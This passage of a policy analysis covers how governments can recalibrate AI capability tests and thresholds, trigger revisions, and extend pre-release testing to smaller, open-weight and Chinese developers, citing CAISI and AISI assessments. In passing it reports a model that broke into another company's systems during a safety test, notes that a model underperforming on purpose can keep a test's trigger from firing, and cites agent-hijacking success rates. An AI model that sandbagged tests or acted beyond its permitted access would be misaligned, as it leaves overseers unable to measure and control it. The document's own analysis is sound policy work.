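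P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the old test scores 50%. If the new test is two units harder, θ − b is −2 and the same model scores

1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

A 50% cut-off on the old test is therefore equivalent to a 12% cut-off on the new one. If officials kept the cut-off at 50%, they would raise the threshold by two units of ability. A model would then have to be able to score 88% on the old test to enter the strict class, and every model that scored between 50% and 88% on that test would drop out of the class while being just as dangerous as before.

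To find out how much harder the new test is, testers can give both tests to the same models. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

Suppose a reference model scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. The log-odds of a correct answer are about 1 on the old test and −1 on the new one. The model's ability is the same, so the difference of 2 must come from the tests. Testers should repeat this with several models. If the difference varies widely from model to model, the two tests are probably measuring different skills. Open-weight models make good references because a developer cannot withdraw them or change them without notice.

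Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same idea to join 38 benchmarks that no single model had taken in full. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the first formula, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra term α is the slope, which depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. The researchers used the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they fixed one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

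The slope can change the equivalent cut-off a lot. The 12% figure assumes a slope of 1 on both tests. If the new test had a slope of 2, the cut-off would be under 2%, and with a slope of 0.5 it would be 27%. Very low cut-offs are hard to use because scores near them are imprecise. On a 40-task test, 12% is about five tasks, and the 95% interval around that score runs from roughly 2% to 22%. A replacement test should therefore include plenty of tasks whose difficulty is near the threshold, even if the leading models find them easy.

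The method has several limits for a government. It reduces ability to one number, but models differ in their strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. An average could hide a large gain in hacking if results elsewhere were weak, so officials would need a separate scale for each danger. Each scale would then have fewer scores, which is a problem because the method needs many models that have been tested on more than one benchmark. The researchers left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

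A new test's difficulty is also hard to estimate when nearly every model fails it, because the scores are on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. An official who relied on such an estimate would set the converted cut-off too low and put some safer models in the strict class. The official would also expect models to pass the test later than they will.

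Faults in the underlying tests, such as wrong answers in the scoring key or too small a computing budget, also carry over to the common scale. Officials can reduce this risk by running the old test and its replacement side by side for a few months before retiring the old one.

None of this shows whether the threshold itself is right. Officials may have good reasons to make it stricter, for instance if attackers have found easier targets. But they should announce that decision separately from any change in how they measure models. Otherwise a developer cannot tell whether its model changed class because of the new measurement or the stricter threshold.

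### Revising by calendar, by event or by forecast

According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the AI Office should coordinate updates to the European Code at least every two years, so the first should come by about August 2027. The chairs had recommended a regular cycle because companies can plan for it. California also has a regular cycle, with recommendations every year.

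A fixed schedule ensures that rules are reviewed regularly, but it makes no allowance for changes between reviews. If reviews start every two years, a change that comes at a random time will come a year before the next review on average. If the review then took nine months, as drafting the Code did, the rules would be updated an average of 21 months after the change. At the pace METR currently measures, the length of task that leading models can handle would grow about a hundredfold from one review to the next.

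Reviews triggered by events can start sooner than scheduled ones. A government might open a review when a model shows a new ability, something goes wrong, or most models pass a test. The Code can also be updated early in response to new technology, emerging risks or experience of enforcement. Developers that sign it must reassess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate, according to the law firm Kennedys.

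Incidents are the most persuasive trigger for a revision, but the worst to depend on, because someone may already have been harmed. Officials also have to hear about them. The EU learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. A new ability can trigger a revision earlier, but only if someone is testing for it.

The easiest trigger to automate seems to be a test that most models pass. A government could promise to start replacing a test once the best model scores 80%. Ho and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of how soon that might happen: models have to gain 2 × ln 4 / α units of capability to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark, where α is the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 5, that is about 0.55 units, which is what the leading models gained each year in the researchers' data. Such a test would go from hard to nearly useless in about a year. A test with a wider range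 of tasks would last longer because its slope is gentler.

This trigger can fail when a test is faulty or a model underperforms on purpose, because scores then stay low and nobody sees a reason to re-examine the test. It can also come too late if building a replacement takes longer than models take to pass everything on the current test.

A forecast gives officials time to build the test before the ability appears. AISI had its Cooling Tower range ready before any model could finish it, so the institute could see when one did. Under the European Code, developers must estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. The AI Office can compare the companies' forecasts and ask about any that seem to put the date too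 late.

Forecasters usually extend a trend, so they miss changes in it. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just before developers introduced reasoning models, would have been slightly too low. They also tried to build a way to detect sudden acceleration. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations, on average, where the pace had not changed.

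That false alarm rate matters a lot if real accelerations are rare. Suppose one happens in 10% of the periods that officials check, and the alarm catches 90% of them. Then only about a fifth of alarms would be real:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.38) ≈ 21%

An alarm like this is a reasonable ground for ordering new tests, but a poor one for changing companies' duties.

Forecasting also needs people with time to do it. In 2025 the chairs of the Code complained that the AI Office's staff were always working to urgent deadlines and that scanning the frontier was "nobody's job", and they asked for a separate foresight unit. The office has since done some of this work. In November 2026 it presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum, according to Uuk, but a presentation does not oblige anyone to revise a test.

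The three triggers work best for different parts of a regime. Forecasts are good enough for deciding which tests to build, since the worst result of a wrong forecast is a test that nobody needs yet. Events justify changing a threshold or a procedure. Scheduled reviews are a useful backstop because they require officials to explain why they have left something unchanged.

### Quick changes and predictable rules

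Developers plan large training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply when the runs finish. A company might plan a run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. If the Commission halved the threshold during the run, the company would have to notify officials, write a safety framework and find outside evaluators. It might have to delay its launch even if the model were safe.

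interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* describes the underlying problem. Very specific rules can be obsolete before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The usual European answer is to pass a broad law and have standards bodies supply the technical detail, but this takes years. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed two deadlines before publishing the first in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The Commission had not yet asked for any on general-purpose models.

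The Code fills that gap and is easier to change, partly because it is not law. The original Act let the Commission give a code legal force across the EU through an implementing act, but the Digital Omnibus removed that option. However, companies that follow the Code do not get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following an official European standard.

One compromise is to fix the principles in law and put the details in documents that officials can change. Article 55 of the AI Act requires only state-of-the-art evaluation, and the Commission can use delegated acts to update the Annex XIII criteria for designating a model. The Code is more detailed, and the AI Office can add guidance at any time. Article 56 also requires the office to encourage the review of codes as new standards emerge, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*.

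The drawback is that the "state of the art" changes without announcement. A developer that repeats last year's tests may no longer comply with the law, even though its text is unchanged. The AI Office would give companies a clear date for switching methods if it published dated guidance listing those it no longer considers adequate.

Version numbers help for the same reason. The Code requires developers to record how and why they changed their frameworks, with a version number and a date. Governments could do the same for their tests and report every score with the test version used. Even a classified benchmark could have a public version number, so that outsiders could see that the NSA was maintaining it without seeing any of its tasks.

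Notice periods give companies time to adapt, but late publication can easily erode them. EU lawmakers set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for completing the Code so that developers would have three months before their duties began on 2 August. The Code came out on 10 July, which left about three weeks. The German lobbying submission had asked for extra time, and companies in effect got some, because the Commission could not fine anyone until a year after the duties began.

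Regulators could also apply a new threshold only to training runs that start after a certain date. That protects plans already under way, but it gives developers a reason to start early or to keep extending an old run. They could limit this by setting a final date after which the new threshold applies to every model.

The fair amount of notice depends on what is changing. Officials can replace secret test tasks without notice, because developers do not need to know the tasks to comply and might train their models for them if they did. Officials should give some months' notice before changing the threshold, and more before imposing new duties that require a company to hire people.

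For emergencies, the chairs of the Code would allow updates that take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases. Without such a procedure, officials may improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June when it gave Anthropic less than ninety minutes. An emergency change could expire after a few months unless officials confirmed it through the normal process, which would let them act quickly without making a hasty rule permanent.

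## Extending a regime to more developers

Officials can't use better tests on models they have no access to. The American testing centre has widened its access to companies since August 2024, when it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, by which time it was called CAISI.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, do research with the companies and share information with them. Experts from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that works on AI and national security. NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Such memoranda usually create no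 enforceable duties, so a company could probably stop cooperating without breaking the law.

CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by May, or about two a month since the first agreements. The centre gets $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If it spent everything on two evaluations a month, it would have a little over $400,000 for each. Going from two companies to five could easily double the number of models to test, which would halve the money for each evaluation. The centre also had no permanent director in November.

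Meta, Nvidia and Amazon are not among the five companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September, and Stan reported that the signatories have promised minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. But none of the commitments with a deadline gives government testers access to a model. Meta's absence is a real gap because the company disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

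### Smaller closed developers

The computing for a test is cheap, but skilled people cost far more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or about $850 for ten runs. If a thorough evaluation of four risks takes 400 person-days at $1,000 a day, the labor costs $400,000. That is 2% of yearly revenue for a company with $20 million and 0.002% for one with $20 billion.

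A government that runs the tests itself takes over much of this cost, but the developer still has to supply staff to answer questions and special versions of the model. OpenAI could keep technical experts in Washington while CAISI tested GPT-5.6. A company with 30 employees might have to stop other work to do the same.

Governments usually extend a regime to more developers by giving some of them lighter duties, and California bases its tiers on revenue. But a developer with little revenue can still build a highly capable model. The Chinese developer Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, far below California's $500 million line, yet CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. If Z.ai passed the compute threshold and had no large affiliates, it would get the lighter duties.

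A tier based on a quick test would follow the danger more closely. Suppose that 50 small developers each submit a model, that a preliminary screen takes five person-days, and that 10% of the models score high enough to need the full 400. The total is

50 × 5 + 5 × 400 = 2,250 person-days

Testing all 50 models fully would take 20,000. A screen to decide which models get the full evaluation can miss dangerous ones. If two of the 50 models are dangerous and the screen independently catches each one 90% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Officials would therefore want a low cut-off on the screen, even if it sent some harmless models on to the full evaluation.

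Small companies also complain that they have not been kept informed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House left most smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings on its framework. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. Those companies would avoid a review, but any that expect to catch up within a year cannot prepare for the rules without seeing them.

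A developer without a testing agreement may also lose customers. Nolan describes a worry among smaller and open-source developers that buyers will favour "government-approved" models. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that choosing a supplier without official favour was a "massive contagion risk", especially for businesses that want federal contracts. A testing agreement does not certify that a model is safe, and having one did not stop the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Buyers who mistake an agreement for a seal of approval still give an advantage to the five companies that have one. Published criteria and an open application process would remove most of this advantage if CAISI had enough staff to handle the applications.

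### Open-weight developers

A review before release works best when the developer can still fix or withdraw the model afterwards, which is impossible once people have copies of the weights. Missing a dangerous model is therefore more harmful when its weights are open, so officials should act on weaker evidence. If C is the harm from a false alarm and L is the harm from a miss, they should act when the probability of danger exceeds C / (C + L). This threshold is 10% when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If irreversibility doubles the harm from a miss, it falls to 1 / (1 + 18), or about 5%. Testers also have to judge what an open-weight model could do after strangers have retrained it and removed its refusals, which is harder than testing the version in front of them.

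The case against restricting open models is also substantial. AISI notes that users can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to model weights.

Developers can reduce the risk by releasing a model in stages. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In Z.ai's own tests, the model had trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer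 publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay (quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

The gap between launch and the release of the weights is probably the best time to review these models. Testers can buy access like any other customer, and the developer can still decide not to release the weights. But a two-week gap is short. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a full 31 days after that model's release.

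The American framework reportedly leaves out open models. It also states that it should not be read as restricting them once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. American developers of open models thus avoid a wait of up to 30 days. But Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could choose to submit a model.

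Critics of the exclusion say it favours China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The advantage is small, because Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer for an American review anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for their models.

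The exclusion matters more for open models made in America, which officials could have asked to see. CAISI may still be able to test these models, because NIST's description of the company agreements does not distinguish between open and closed models. For example, CAISI could ask to test a successor to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss before its release.

### Testing Chinese models without consent

A government can test a foreign model without permission if the model is public. Buying access through the developer's service is easy, but the developer can log the questions and may change the model during testing. Using downloaded weights avoids both problems. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's mandate includes assessing the capabilities of "adversary" systems and looking for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone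 can trigger later.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI checked its setup by repeating two public benchmarks, and got the scores that Z.ai had reported. It accessed the American models through their developers' services, with the outer filters switched off for the capability tests.

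CAISI has published a series of such evaluations, starting with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

| Chinese model | Published | Tests | Result against American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | 19 benchmarks | Best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | 8 capability benchmarks and a censorship test | 40% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
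| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | 9 benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | 9 capability benchmarks, with tests of safeguards and hijacking | About six months behind overall and four in hacking |
| Kimi K3, tested with AISI | 23 July 2026 | An exploit benchmark and The Last Ones | 17 of 32 steps on the range, against 28.5 for the best models |

To express a gap in months, CAISI (2026) fits all the results with the same model from educational testing that can convert a cut-off from one test to another. It then puts ability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

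10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then looked for the date when the best American models were at DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

Officials can assess a new model quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a network-attack test, in one of ten attempts, so it could attack a small, weakly defended network without help once it had access. On an exploit benchmark of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of a target, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20.

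The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits. None of 31 public techniques for hijacking an agent worked on it. That was a clear improvement on 2025, when agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow an attacker's instructions. These results matter mainly to businesses that use the models as supplied, because an attacker can remove the safeguards.

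### How far to trust the gap

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performs level with models released only two months before it. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics benchmarks. But it scored 32% on a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%, and 44% on a private software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI has the stronger case. It fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it included private tests that no developer could have trained on. The mathematics scores were all above 95%, too high to be informative. Still, CAISI's single figure for the gap in months depends on its choice to weight the five fields equally. The published error of 28 points equals only about half a month of progress at the pace American models were improving, so the choice of fields affects the result much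 more than chance does. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

Small changes in the test set-up can also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance in its own comparison and thinks it slightly underrated them.

AISI gave the models it compared the same number of tokens, but at advertised prices a range run that cost $85 with Opus cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 97%. V4 Pro did poorly on the range and might fail every time, but for a cheaper model that sometimes succeeds, a comparison at equal cost would show a smaller gap than one at equal token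 counts.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less, but by the following spring it had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI compares Chinese models with the cheapest American model of similar ability, which is the right comparison for a buyer. AISI's comparison is more useful for working out what an attacker gains when an open model catches up with an expensive closed one.

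The politics around the reports are another reason to read them with care. When the 2025 evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is also charged with ensuring American dominance in international standards, which makes it an awkward judge of foreign competitors. Its later reports read more neutrally and credit Chinese models where they did well. CAISI noted, for instance, that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. AISI also found, as CAISI did, that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at narrow hacking tasks.

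All these gaps are relative to publicly available American models. The gap to the companies' internal models is larger, and CAISI's published figures do not measure it.

### Routes to wider coverage

Governments can extend a regime in at least six ways, which differ in whom they reach.

| Route | Who it reaches | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| More voluntary agreements | Developers that want good relations with the government | Any developer that declines |
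| Statute | Developers above a threshold that do business in the jurisdiction | Developers below the threshold, and foreign ones with no assets there |
| Purchasing rules | Companies that sell to the government | Companies with enough private customers |
| Conditions on cloud hosts | Developers whose models run on regulated clouds | Users with their own hardware or a foreign host |
| Tests after release | Any developer with a public model | Developers that keep a model internal or sell it to a few clients |
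| Recognition of foreign results | Developers that another country has already tested | Developers that no partner country tests |

Agreements are the quickest way to cover more developers, and Meta, Nvidia and Amazon are the obvious candidates. But companies sign only if they see some benefit, which excludes Chinese developers and perhaps the most reckless American ones.

Only a statute can compel a developer to hand over a model before release. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Enforcement is harder when a foreign company posts its weights on a public website, because it may earn nothing in Europe and have no office there. The Commission could threaten a fine of €15 million but might have no way to collect it. The US government would have the same trouble enforcing the federal bills now before Congress against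 Chinese developers.

Purchasing rules can extend a regime to more developers without a new law. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluations when the government chooses models for its USAi platform (NIST). A good result could help a small company compete with better-known suppliers. But officials can use purchasing to punish a company, as they did with Anthropic. Developers will be wary of a test if they think the result depends on politics.

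Governments can regulate Chinese models without their developers' help mainly by setting conditions on the companies that host them. In 2025 the US administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios. No host could honestly guarantee that, so the order would have worked much like a ban. Officials also considered issuing an advisory discouraging use of Chinese models and putting their developers on the Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence.

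How well a hosting rule would work depends on the hardware a model needs. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 320 gigabytes of memory. That is far too much for a laptop, but a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes. The rule would therefore affect most small businesses and amateurs, who rent computing power. A criminal group with money or a foreign intelligence service could avoid it by buying a server or renting one abroad. A milder rule could require hosts to keep filters in place and watch for attacks, which would preserve most of the benefits of open models for honest users.

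Tests after release can cover the most developers, and CAISI has shown that they work. They cannot prevent a release, but they can warn people. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix their systems, using the best closed models, before an open model with similar abilities arrives. But a warning helps only if officials publish it. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

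### Recognition and the international network

Developers that operate in several countries would save a lot of work if one government accepted another's evaluation results, and so would the governments, particularly those with small testing teams. No such arrangement was public by early December, but the components for one exist.

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in San Francisco in November 2024. In early joint exercises, several of the network's institutes ran the same tests on the same models to see where their methods gave different results. The network has since published lists of good practices and open questions, as well as its July advice on automated tests. This groundwork is useful because a country can hardly rely on a foreign score without knowing the token limit and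 prompts used to produce it. But the network has no power to demand access to a model, and China is not a member.

The American and British institutes work together most closely. They tested a model together before its release in 2024, and they shared the work of evaluating Kimi K3. A joint test is easier to trust than a foreign report because each side can see how the other got its results.

Full recognition would also mean fewer independent checks, so one institute's mistake would be more likely to go unnoticed. A sensible compromise would be to recognise routine results, such as a score far below any threshold, and repeat the tests for models near a threshold.

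Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than method. The United States could share its classified benchmark with a close ally like Britain, but probably not with all ten members of the network. Axios' sources did not know whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner with early access to covered models. The administration dropped its request that companies hold new models back from AISI, which The Straits Times called a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. Britain still depends on American goodwill for early access to most of the models it wants to test, so it has a strong interest in a written agreement that would hold even if the administration changed its mind again.
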